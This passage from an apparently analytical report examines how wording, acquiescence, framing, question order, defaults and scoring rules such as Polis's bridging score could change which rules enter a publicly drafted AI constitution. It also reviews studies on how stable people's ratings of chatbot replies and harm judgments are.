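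The two-point drop in the earlier example lowered GAC by 0.034, which is less than one standard error. A statement that would score 0.75 among all Americans would still fall below the cutoff in about three out of ten samples.

Under the same assumptions, if the organizers had repeated the vote with a new sample but the same 275 statements and cutoff, about 30 statements (11%) would have changed status by chance. That is more than the 18 or so that would flip if a new wording lowered agreement with every statement by two points in each group. This baseline is rough, and the true one could be higher, because the calculation treats the opinion groups as fixed and a new sample might divide differently. If someone reworded the 2023 statements, ran the process once more and found 30 flips, that would not be evidence of a wording effect.

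### When every statement moves together

The 0.723 cutoff was just the score at which the organizers reached 95 ideas. If every statement had lost two points in each group, the cutoff would have fallen too, and the constitution would have been almost the same. The drop from 0.731 to 0.697 would have removed a rule only if the scores of competing rules had not dropped as well.

Adding the same amount *d* to every statement's agreement in both groups barely changes the ranking, because each statement's GAC rises by *d*(*p₁* + *p₂*) + *d*². Statements with similar scores usually have similar values of *p₁* + *p₂*, so their scores rise by about the same amount and only near-ties switch ranks. Statements with agreement close to 100% are an exception because their agreement can't rise much further.

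The table below compares the two kinds of shift for four invented rules. Agreement is the same in both groups and starts at 88% for citing sources, 86% for answering dose questions, 84% for admitting errors and 83% for keeping replies short.

| Version | GAC: sources, doses, errors, short replies | Cutoff of 0.723 adopts | Top two | Majority adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69 | sources, doses | sources, doses | all four |
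| Every rule gains 4 points | 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.76 | all four | sources, doses | all four |
| Only the dose rule loses 4 points | 0.77, 0.67, 0.71, 0.69 | sources | sources, errors | all four |

An unusually agreeable sample would produce something like the second row. A single word could produce the third row, for example if the dose rule mentioned overdoses. Other changes affect a group of rules. If the instructions had warned participants about scams, support might have risen for every rule on fraud and for few others. Such shifts can reorder a ranking even though no statement's wording has changed.

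*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether vague statements get more cross-group support, as they might, since people who disagree can each read their own meaning into a vague rule. It found no significant association between ambiguity and cross-group support in any of four sets of statements and Polis votes on other subjects. This is some reassurance that vague wording does not shift support for individual statements, but the paper compared different statements, so it could not show whether making one rule vaguer changes its support.

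### Other ways to choose the winners

With a fixed cutoff, the number of adopted rules can vary, so a shift in support for every statement can add or remove many rules at once. Top-N selection, which adopts a set number of the highest-ranked statements, largely avoids this, although whenever one rule drops out, another replaces it. Organizers who expect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, have good reason to prefer top-N selection. It makes less sense when the number of good rules is uncertain, because it fills every place even if people don't much like the last statement.

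Majority rule would have been far less sensitive to small shifts in 2023. A product of two shares can't exceed either of them, so every statement with a GAC of at least 0.723 had at least about 72% agreement in each group. Even a wording effect of twenty points would have left all of these statements with a majority. However, at least half of the 275 statements would have passed, including many that the organizers left out. Majority rule can also lead to the adoption of a rule that a smaller group detests, whereas such a rule would have a low GAC.

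Even among methods that look for agreement between groups, the choice of formula matters. Remesh, another online consultation platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, while Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) give an example with groups of 70 and 30 people in which 60 of the 100 approve a statement. If approval is 60% in each group, Remesh's score is 0.60 and Polis's is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group approve but only 30 in the large one do, Remesh's score falls to 0.43 and Polis's rises to 0.43. The two platforms would therefore rank statements with these approval patterns in opposite orders. Such reversals may be uncommon, since *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found that the lowest approval rate and the product closely track each other in practice.

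Blair and colleagues object to relying on one division of participants into groups. To score a statement, they instead split participants by whether they approve of each of the other statements, calculate a score for each split, and average the results. In tests on Polis votes and French presidential election data, these averages were significantly more robust to missing votes than Polis's method. Averaging would also remove the drop from 0.7225 to 0.614 when two groups become three, because nobody has to choose the number of groups.

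Organizers could instead ask participants to rank statements against each other. Participants who tend to agree with every statement cannot rank them all first, so acquiescence largely disappears. The result then depends on which statements are listed and how the organizers count the rankings. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, 2026) criticize one common method, the Schulze rule, because it can let a slight majority override everyone else. They prefer outcomes in the "proportional veto core", which gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. For example, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it.

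### Near-duplicates and merged rules

Polis participants can agree with several similar statements, so near-duplicates don't split an idea's support. But if a process has room for ten rules and four versions of "be honest" qualify, the duplicates displace three other rules. The 2023 organizers avoided this by counting distinct ideas instead of statements. As a side effect, a sentence that contained three new ideas used up three of the 95 places.

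Duplicates also give an idea more chances to pass. Suppose one version of the dose rule has a 40% chance of reaching the cutoff. If three versions each had that chance independently, at least one would pass 78% of the time. The real advantage is smaller because the same participants vote on all three, but ideas that many people submit in different words still benefit. If moderators delete duplicates before the vote, the idea loses this advantage, and whether it passes depends on the wording they kept.

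Participants in 2023 voted on an average of 38 statements each, so duplicate versions of a rule would probably split votes that could have gone to one version. If each of two versions received 35 votes per group instead of 70, the standard error would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07.

Merging statements after the vote creates a different problem, because nobody has voted on the merged sentence. Huang and colleagues merged a statement asking for thoughtful and truthful answers with another asking for honest help with information, producing a principle that asks for all of these qualities. If 86% of each group agree with each of two statements, the share who agree with both could be anywhere from 72% to 86%. If only those people would accept the merged rule, its GAC would be between 0.52 and 0.74, although both original statements passed. For the statements Huang and colleagues merged, most people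 who want one quality presumably want the others. A merged rule is more likely to lose support when one half restricts the other, as in "answer dose questions and always refer the user to a doctor".

More sophisticated methods do not fully solve the problem of duplicates. In theory, adding exact copies of an alternative does not change the result under the Schulze rule. Chooi and colleagues point out that this holds only if every voter treats the copies alike, and that near-copies can still change the winner. Ignoring copies can also have unwelcome results. If there are 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, a slight majority can make the insult win under the Schulze rule. Under the proportional veto core, the minority could block the insult because it prefers the other 99 statements. But this method counts copies by design, so anyone who can add or delete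 them can change what a minority can veto. The averages that Blair and colleagues propose have a related weakness. Ten versions of a dose rule would define ten nearly identical splits, so disagreement about doses would count about ten times.

### Choosing rules from incomplete votes

All of these methods must handle missing votes. In 2023, participants voted on about 14% of the statements on average. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports a figure of about 5% for a Polis consultation on ride-sharing in Taiwan. Halpern and colleagues treat selecting statements as electing a committee and ask when it can guarantee "justified representation". If *n* people choose *k* statements, this standard requires that in every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve some statement in common, at least one member approves a statement on the final list.

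They proved that a platform can guarantee this even when each person votes on only a small fraction of the statements, as long as it uses earlier votes to decide what to show later participants. If it decides everything in advance, the number of participants it needs can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. In tests on 13 Polis datasets, with missing votes filled in by a statistical model, their adaptive method met a sufficient condition for fair representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most-approved statements met it in 62%, even with access to every vote. A selection can still be fair without meeting this condition.

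These results have limited relevance to an AI constitution made up of widely popular rules. Before their tests, Halpern and colleagues removed statements that more than 60% of participants approved, because these made representation trivial. That cutoff would have removed every statement that qualified for the 2023 public constitution. With 1,002 participants and 75 principles, justified representation protects groups as small as 14 people, but it requires only that one of the 14 approve one principle. A list that includes honesty and respect will almost certainly meet that requirement.

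Representing participants is harder when their opinions are divided. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several methods of selecting opinions from Remesh discussions about protest among Americans. On the divisive questions, it counted the participants who approved none of the selected opinions. Choosing the most-approved opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Looking for agreement across political groups left fewer people out, and methods designed for proportional representation usually did best when selecting only two or three opinions. No method was best on every measure.

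Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, ran a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample to compare Polis's summaries with those from two newer methods. One method, based on social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting), is designed to cover all perspectives. The other, based on argumentation theory, is designed to keep comments within each perspective from contradicting one another. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social choice method consistently outperformed Polis's. The trial is good evidence that the choice of method affects whether people feel represented, but it did not test whether any of the methods would select the same statements after a change of wording.

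A summary can represent people with opposing views by including them all. But if a constitution includes instructions both to answer dose questions and to refuse them, someone still has to decide which instruction applies. For a single model's rules, a score that rewards broad agreement is therefore easier to defend than proportional representation, even though it may exclude rules that matter a great deal to a minority.

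Most of these guarantees take the votes as given, so they offer no protection if different wording would have changed those votes. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) comes closest to addressing this. In its method, an AI model estimates how strongly each person would support a statement, and the guarantee of proportional representation provably weakens gradually as the estimates get worse. The same mathematics could in principle cover wording effects if organizers knew the most that rewording could change anyone's rating. This approach would help more with a detailed rating scale than with Polis votes, where any change between "agree" and "disagree" is a complete reversal.

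## Survey experiments on agreement, wording, order and defaults

In the 2023 process, a shift of two percentage points in agreement could have changed the outcome for about 18 candidate rules. Survey researchers measure how much rewording a question shifts answers by running split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question. These experiments show which effects an organizer should worry about, but most deal with politics, public services or health, so the effect sizes may not carry over to questions about a chatbot.

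### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

To measure acquiescence, researchers show half of a sample a statement and the other half its negation. If more people agree with the statement than disagree with the negation, some respondents are probably agreeing regardless of content. Two political scientists tried this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China, mostly on political facts, rumors and conspiracy theories. For 52 of the questions, the original statement produced more apparent belief than the negation did. The gap reached 43 points when they asked Chinese respondents about Barack Obama's birthplace.

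A few of the questions were about how people ought to behave, which makes them more like rules for a chatbot. In the US sample, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed when the statement said that candidates need not accept one. When asked whether ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, 24% agreed, but only 12% disagreed when the statement said that people do not need to be. These pairs are not exact opposites, since only one of the violence statements contained "sometimes", but that doesn't explain the overall bias, which was no smaller in the 35 pairs that differed only by a "not" and minor changes to the verb. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions did not remove the bias.

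In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein found that the size of the effect depends heavily on who is answering. The original analysis had linked acquiescence to low education, as had decades of earlier research. But in one survey, 14 of the 2,055 respondents had an education level recorded as −3105, a code for "none of the above" that the analysis had treated as a number. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most.

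To explain this odd result, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels. On Lucid, which had supplied the original sample, the average gap between the two versions was about 12 points (2,193 respondents), compared with 15 points in 2020, and respondents who reported postgraduate degrees stood out again. On a higher-quality panel run by Bovitz (3,036 respondents), the gap was 5 points and did not vary with education. Cruz and colleagues conclude that careless and fraudulent respondents, including people who lied about having a degree, had produced the pattern. Attention checks weakened but did not eliminate it on Lucid.

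An organizer's choice of survey company can therefore matter as much as the wording. The size of the acquiescence effect also matters, because two contradictory rules can easily each win a majority if the effect is close to 15 points, but not if it is close to 5.

### How contradictory rules can both win

Suppose a share *a* of participants agree with anything, and a share *p* of the others favor a rule. If those others answer consistently, then

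agreement with the rule = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

agreement with its opposite = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

Suppose 15% of participants agree with any statement they are shown, and 55% of the rest think the chatbot should answer questions about medication doses. Then 61.75% of all participants will agree that it should answer them, and 53.25% will agree that it should not. Under majority rule, an organizer will adopt a permission after asking only about the first statement, or a ban after asking only about the second.

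The two figures add up to 115%. Each consistent participant agrees with exactly one statement and each acquiescent participant agrees with both, so the sum is always 1 + *a*. The organizer can subtract 100% to get the 15%, then calculate the opinion of everyone else as (61.75 − 15)/85 = 55%.

If only 5% of participants agree with anything, as the gap on the Bovitz panel would imply, 57.25% agree with the permission and 47.75% with the opposite rule, so only the permission wins a majority. Both rules win majorities when *a*, the share of participants who agree with anything, is greater than (*p* − 0.5)/*p*, where *p* is the share of consistent participants who favor the more popular rule. The threshold is 9% when *p* is 55%, 17% when it is 60%, and 29% when it is 70%, so contradictory majorities are a risk mainly for contested rules. They could hardly have occurred under the 2023 scoring method,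 because its cutoff corresponded to about 85% agreement. Two opposite statements could both have reached that cutoff only if about 70% of participants had agreed with anything.

The calculation assumes that the statements are exact opposites, that everyone votes one way or the other, that people acquiesce equally to both versions, and that nobody else misreads them. The last assumption is doubtful, because *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) found that statements containing "not" got less reliable answers than statements without it. Suppose 80% of the consistent participants favor the dose rule, but one in ten of all consistent participants overlooks the "not" in the reversed version. Agreement with the two statements then adds up to about 120%, and the organizer would conclude that 20% of participants agree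 with anything, although only 15% do.

Passing causes the opposite error, because if many participants pass, agreement with the two statements may add up to less than 100% even when some people agree with both. Calculating the percentages only among those who voted corrects this, if those who pass are as acquiescent as the rest.

A simpler correction is to average the share who agree with the rule (61.75%) and the share who disagree with its opposite (46.75%), which gives 54.25%. This is slightly lower than 55% because averaging counts acquiescent participants as evenly divided, while the earlier method leaves them out. The difference is small here, but it would matter for a rule with 90% support.

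Neither method works if every statement in a survey is worded in the same direction, because participants have no chance to contradict themselves. *Agree to agree* applies statistical corrections to such surveys, including the British Election Study, and produces results closer to those from balanced sets of statements. These corrections require further assumptions about how acquiescent people answer.

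In 160 tests, *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) found that acquiescence could also badly distort the measured strength of the relationship between two attitudes, and could even make a negative relationship look positive. The same simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose 55% of consistent participants favor each of two rules, and supporters of one are slightly more likely to oppose the other, with a correlation of −0.10. Adding 15% who agree with both rules changes the correlation to +0.02. Polis forms its opinion groups from patterns in the votes, so acquiescence could in principle change which participants are grouped together, and therefore the GAC scores. Collecting votes on reversed statements would not be enough to resolve the problem, because *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* also found that results varied with the method of correction.

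### Replacing "agree" and "disagree"

An organizer could instead avoid agree-or-disagree questions. For example, the survey could ask how often the chatbot should answer dose questions, with options from "never" to "always", rather than whether people agree that "the chatbot should usually answer dose questions". Survey researchers call these item-specific options and disagree about how much they help.

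*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence in favor of item-specific options. It reports experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews probability samples across Europe. Respondents answered questions on the same topics in more than one format, so the researchers could separate opinions from random error and from habits tied to a format. Each question's quality score, from 0 to 1, is its reliability multiplied by its validity. For three questions on immigration in 23 countries, the average scores were 0.85 to 0.89 with item-specific options and 0.48 to 0.51 with a five-point agree/disagree scale.

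Those figures overstate the advantage of the item-specific questions, which came in the main interview, while the agree/disagree ones came in a supplement at the end. When Saris and colleagues repeated the item-specific questions in the supplement, their scores fell to 0.76 or 0.77, still much better than the agree/disagree scores. The two formats also asked about different things. The item-specific version asked whether a country should let in many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the other asked whether it should let in more. Someone who wants to keep a high level of immigration unchanged could answer "many" to the first and "disagree" to the second.

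In another of their experiments, on how doctors treat patients, item-specific options did much better on two questions in 14 countries. On a third question, about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, they did worse than one of the agree/disagree versions. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents did not know the answer. Questions about AI could have the same problem, since better answer options do not give participants knowledge they lack.

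In *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), Lelkes and Weiss question whether replacing agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones helps. They used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, which asked about political efficacy (a person's sense of being able to understand and influence politics) in both formats. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce, where they should have helped most. Lelkes and Weiss suggest that either the agree/disagree format does little harm or item-specific options do not fix the problems it causes.

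*Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) reviews 20 experiments. The table shows how many of them favored each format. Some measured only one or two of the outcomes.

| Outcome | Item-specific better | Agree/disagree better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Less acquiescence | 4 | 0 | 4 |

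Dykema and colleagues recommend item-specific questions for most purposes, and the counts of findings lean that way, but the most common finding on validity is no difference between question formats. The University of Wisconsin's survey center (UWSC), reporting on its own randomized study of 64 people, also describes the evidence as more mixed than one might expect.

Most of this dispute is about reliability and validity, which, as these studies measure them, describe how well a question distinguishes between respondents. That matters little for choosing rules, because an organizer needs to know how the format affects totals. If a format raised everyone's answer by the same amount, its quality score would not fall, but a rule that would otherwise have failed might pass.

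YouGov, a polling company, tested the effect of wording in Britain with a question about Ukraine. When it asked whether people agreed that the government was not doing enough to help, 22% agreed. Adding the words "or disagree" to the question made no meaningful difference (24%). When YouGov asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the drop of five to seven points to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some of the drop may instead have come from people who mildly agreed with the statement but chose "about the right amount", an option only the last version offered.

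The exact labels on an agree/disagree scale seem to matter less. In *Is there a Single Best Way*, Schick, Behr and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,010 Germans to one of four versions of the scale used in well-known surveys. The versions differed in whether the opposite of "agree" was "reject" or "do not agree", and in how strong the end labels were. They found no systematic differences on 15 questions about health information, doctors, homosexuality and curiosity. With only about 250 people per version, the experiment could have missed shifts of a few points.

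### Negative words

Experiments have often found that people are less likely to support a ban when asked whether to "forbid" something than when asked whether to "allow" it, even though acquiescence should have the opposite effect. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. "Forbid" apparently sounds harsher than "not allow", although the two policies are the same in practice.

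Reluctance to endorse a harsh word complicates the calculation with opposite statements, because it lowers agreement with one of them while acquiescence raises agreement with both. If the two effects are about equally strong, agreement with the two statements adds up to roughly 100%, and an organizer may wrongly conclude that neither effect is present.

Researchers have tested negative wording on a much larger scale through voting advice applications, websites that ask users for their views on a list of policies and then show which party comes closest. *I Don't Know. The Effect of Question Polarity on No-opinion Answers* (Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on one such site before the 2014 municipal election in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. The site had 41,505 visitors. After excluding those who saw a standard version and removing unusable responses, Kamoen and colleagues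 analyzed 31,112 people who had answered positive or negative versions of 16 questions on local policy. They measured how often users chose "no opinion", not which side they took.

Overall, 5.3% of answers were "no opinion" with both the positive and the negative wording, but two types of negative wording had small effects in opposite directions. In ten questions, the negative version contained an explicit negation, such as "cannot cut down on social work", and drew slightly more "no opinion" answers than the positive version (6.1% against 5.8%). In the other six, the negative version used a word with a negative meaning, such as "abolish" or "ban", and drew slightly fewer (4.1% against 4.6%).

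Both effects are tiny. On Polis, where a pass counts against a statement, if passes rose by half a percentage point in each of two groups, a GAC near the 2023 cutoff would fall by less than 0.01. But the null result is an average, and an organizer who found no overall effect across a mixture of reworded rules could not assume that wording made no difference to any of them.

Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, examined which side users took, again in voting advice applications. Negative wording had consistent effects, both with explicit negations and with words like "forbid", and these effects occurred mainly among less politically sophisticated users. The questions in these applications closely resemble public input questions, since users give their opinion on one short policy statement after another.

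### Reasons added to a question

Including a reason in a survey statement can affect answers far more than including a negative word. YouGov randomly divided a sample of Britons into three groups to ask about the European Convention on Human Rights. One statement said the UK should leave so that it could better control who enters and leaves the country. The opposing statement said the UK should remain so that everyone could enjoy strict legal protection of their rights. A neutral question asked whether the UK should withdraw or stay.

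| Version | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Neutral question | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Reason for staying | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The final column is what remains after the other two. Compared with the neutral question, giving a reason for leaving raised support for leaving by 18 points, and giving a reason for staying raised support for staying by 13. The undecided group shrank in both cases. The reason for staying barely reduced support for leaving, so it seems mainly to have attracted people who would otherwise have given no opinion. YouGov calls this leading wording, but both leading versions also used an agree/disagree format, so acquiescence probably contributed.

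None of these versions is a reasonable rewording of another by the test in the opening section, because someone who wants to leave would not accept the sentence about legal protection as a fair description of the choice. But Polis participants often write statements that include a reason. Someone might submit "AI should answer dose questions so that people without a doctor can get help." If moderators keep that statement and delete a duplicate that leaves out the reason, the vote measures support for the rule and its reason together.

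A frame can move people's answers in the opposite direction from the one it suggests. Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2019), in *Issue framing in online voting advice applications*, tested short headings above policy statements with 27,404 respondents. Headings that reflected a left-wing view of the issue and headings that reflected a right-wing view both made answers more left-wing than no heading did, though only among less politically sophisticated respondents. An organizer who gave half the rules a safety heading and the other half a freedom heading could not count on the effects to cancel out.

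### Gains and losses

In a well-known 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the safe program would save 200 people, while the risky one had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version gave an equivalent description in terms of deaths, so 400 people would die under the safe program. In the first version, 72% of students chose the safe program, compared with 22% in the second.

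The Many Labs replication project repeated this experiment in 2014, along with tests of twelve other psychological effects, using more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The framing effect appeared again, at roughly half the original size. One possible explanation for the effect is that some respondents may have thought the safe program was better in the first version than in the second, because "200 people will be saved" does not strictly rule out more being saved. Saying "200 will be saved and 400 will die" removes this ambiguity, but also the difference in framing that the experiment is meant to test.

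Many rules for AI involve a similar tradeoff between a certain small harm and an uncertain large one. For example, a rule that makes a chatbot refuse all dose questions is certain to do some small harm, while a rule that lets it answer has a small chance of causing a fatal mistake. Support for these rules might therefore shift considerably depending on whether a survey describes the people they help or the people they harm. Framing effects in choices between gambles are weaker evidence about simple rules such as "the AI should be honest", which don't present a comparable tradeoff.

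### The order of questions and options

Many Labs also repeated the Cold War experiment on foreign reporters more than sixty years later, with North Korea in place of the Soviet Union, and found the same kind of order effect. The effect has probably lasted because the earlier question gives respondents an argument.

Material shown before a question seems to affect answers less when it contains no argument. In two other Many Labs experiments, showing Americans their flag did not make them more conservative, and a faint picture of money behind the instructions did not make people more supportive of the existing social system. Published studies had reported both effects. Organizers probably do not need to worry much about the pictures on a consultation website.

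Asking the same question twice also seems fairly harmless. Researchers measuring how much a message changes people's minds often ask for their opinion before and after it, which could make people stick to their first answer. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an influential 2021 study that found no such bias. They ran six classic political science experiments on 13,163 American adults in three samples, asking only some of them the main question beforehand, and concluded that asking beforehand is better for most purposes, which is encouraging for deliberative polls.

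An earlier question can also affect how carefully people answer later ones. In a preregistered experiment, Anson (2024, *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*) found that asking three emotionally charged political questions, rather than questions on other topics, increased careless answering by about 1 percentage point. This effect is small, but opening a consultation with its most divisive issue would expose every later question to it.

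The order of the answers under a single question has a more variable effect. In Krosnick and Alwin's experiment on response-order effects, Americans chose the three most important qualities for a child from a list of 13. Respondents who saw the list in reverse order made noticeably different choices, because people favored qualities near the top. A process that asks participants to pick their most important AI principles from a long list could have the same problem.

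Rating scales give people fewer options to read, but Yan, Cernat and Keusch (2025), in *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality*, note a documented tendency to choose points near the start of these scales too. This tendency is not universal. In April 2023, 3,175 members of a Finnish online panel rated ten policy proposals twice, about ten days apart, on scales that differed in number of points, direction, or both. Average support was mostly the same whether the scale ran from good to bad or from bad to good. Where direction did matter, people were less likely to choose the positive end when it came first.

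In the Finnish panel, differences in people's actual views accounted for 76% of the variation in answers, random error for 23%, and the length and direction of the scale together for about 1%. On policy questions like these, a person's answer is much more likely to change for no identifiable reason than because the scale was reversed. Random changes affect totals less than a consistent effect of scale direction would.

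### Preset and existing options

Default effects can be very large. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as an organ donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate, so almost the entire effect came from the non-donor default. Using the midpoint of the two preset versions, 62%, to estimate people's real preference would therefore give a figure 17 points too low.

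A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 tests of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect that size would turn an even split into roughly 75% to 25%. The results varied widely. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and some had no effect. Most of the tests concerned what people would do or buy for themselves, where keeping the default saves effort. When people vote on a rule for other people's chatbots, they can change a preset answer with one click, so the effect might be smaller. But participants may also take a preset answer as expert advice, which they have more reason to want on an unfamiliar subject.

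A rule can also have an advantage because it is already in force. In the Utrecht experiment, the versions that drew more "no opinion" answers were always the ones that described the existing policy. These were the negative versions in the ten questions with an explicit negation and the positive versions in the other six. Kamoen and colleagues suggest that people may find a statement easier to judge when it proposes a change. They could not separate this explanation from one based on the negative words themselves, and proposed a further experiment to do so. Even if they are right, the finding concerns how often people answer, not whether they prefer existing rules.

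Mentioning what a chatbot currently does may therefore raise agreement, by making the existing rule seem endorsed, and may also raise the number of passes, by leaving participants unsure what the question is for. None of these experiments measured the two effects together.

### What makes the effects larger

Changing how a risky choice is framed, adding a reason and presetting an answer have each shifted results by more than ten percentage points, sometimes several times that. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, typically produces a gap of 5 to 15 points between opposite versions of a statement, but it adds much less to measured support for a popular statement. In the simple model, even if 15% of respondents acquiesce, support for a rule rises from 85% to only about 87%. Scale labels, scale direction and charged questions earlier in a survey usually shift results by at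 most a point or two.

The effects seem larger on unfamiliar topics. Chinese respondents acquiesced more than Americans, perhaps because many of the questions were about American conspiracy theories. YouGov chose the European Convention on Human Rights partly because few people have strong views on it. About a quarter usually say they do not know whether Britain should stay in it. Changing the question had a much smaller effect on answers about Ukraine, where views are firmer. But the Convention and Ukraine experiments changed different things, so familiarity may explain only part of the difference.

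The evidence on knowledge and education is less consistent. Wording and headings in voting advice applications mainly affected less politically sophisticated users. The few differences Schick and colleagues found also came largely from less educated respondents. In Finland, people with less interest in politics, less confidence in their understanding of it, or no degree gave slightly noisier answers. Yet Cruz and colleagues found no link between acquiescence and scores on a short political knowledge test. In the better panel, they found no link with education either. Knowing political facts, such as who the vice president is, may have little to do with how carefully someone reads a statement.

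Careless answering is the best-supported explanation for large acquiescence effects, because the same experiment produced more than twice the gap on the weaker panel. It is also the hardest to separate from a real difference between groups. If a survey of a poor panel finds that people with doctorates want looser rules on medical advice, many of the respondents who reported a doctorate may not have one.

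Organizers sometimes pretest a question by asking people what they took it to mean, but this can itself encourage agreement. In *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, Conrad et al. found that directive follow-up questions, which suggest a particular interpretation, can lead people to affirm it, especially younger and less educated respondents. An organizer who asks "did you take 'harmful' to mean physically harmful?" could therefore conclude that a vague rule is clear.

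The 2023 process used screening questions to exclude people unfamiliar with generative AI, which probably made the votes less sensitive to wording. If an organizer admitted everyone, the phrasing of each rule would probably influence the answers more.

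## How stable people's judgments about AI behavior are

Researchers have also studied how stable people's answers about AI are, including their ratings of chatbot replies, judgments of harmful requests, and opinions on regulation. None of this evidence comes from a complete rule-writing process, but some of the tasks resemble those that organizers set, such as OpenAI's ranking of chatbot replies.

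### Scoring the same reply twice

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded what 1,500 people wanted from AI models and how they rated actual replies. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that used the data, describes the task. Participants wrote an opening prompt and scored replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each slider position corresponded to a hidden number from 1 to 100. Participants then continued with the model they had rated highest and scored two more replies at each turn.

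Ghafouri and colleagues searched this data for people who had rated similar content more than once. They used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired prompts whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

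This figure overstates the instability, because similar prompts can have very different replies. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65 of them. In the other 70, people gave different scores to different replies, as PRISM had asked them to do. When Ghafouri and colleagues also required both replies to come from the same model, 44 pairs remained.

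In one of the 44 pairs, a person scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as careless or confused ratings, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. They note that all the unstable ratings of greetings and thanks were non-attitudes. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so this result follows almost directly from the method.

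The 44 pairs are also weak evidence about the questions that matter most for rules, because only four involved ethics or politics, while eighteen involved greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries. Some scores may have changed for reasons other than unstable judgment. Participants often saw several replies at once, so a plain greeting could have looked good beside a garbled one and dull beside a warmer one. It is also hard to return to the same point on a slider without numbers. Ranking replies, as OpenAI's participants did, avoids this problem, because a person's scores can drift by 20 points without changing the order.

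Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, almost three times the pooled rate. Such a gap can arise because raters with more pairs count for more in the pooled rate. For example, if one rater is inconsistent on 9 of 90 pairs and two others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5, the pooled rate is 15% but the median rater's rate is 60%.

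More likely, the two figures cover different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same 0.90 threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, with about 31 pairs per rater. Four replies to one opening prompt make six pairs, so five conversations would produce 30. If most of the pairs arose this way, the higher rate mainly reflects how often people scored competing replies at least 15 points apart.

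The average difference between scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues give as 23.7 points for PRISM, suggests the same thing. If four-fifths of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce that figure. The 44 pairs with identical replies differed by only 35 points on average. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence that a typical person contradicts themselves more than half the time.

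### Similar requests with different harm scores

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful requests to an AI are. The raters were all in the United States and judged the requests without seeing any replies. No rater scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold for matching requests to 0.70, which produced seven pairs. The 100 raters gave 673 pairs of scores for these, and in 240 (35.7%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

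However, Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, one request was more graphic, involved younger children, sought more personal information, or lacked a stated safety purpose, and they expected people to score it higher. In 106 judgments, people scored it more than 15 points higher. So in at least 44% of the 240 "inconsistencies", people noticed a difference that the researchers had also noticed.

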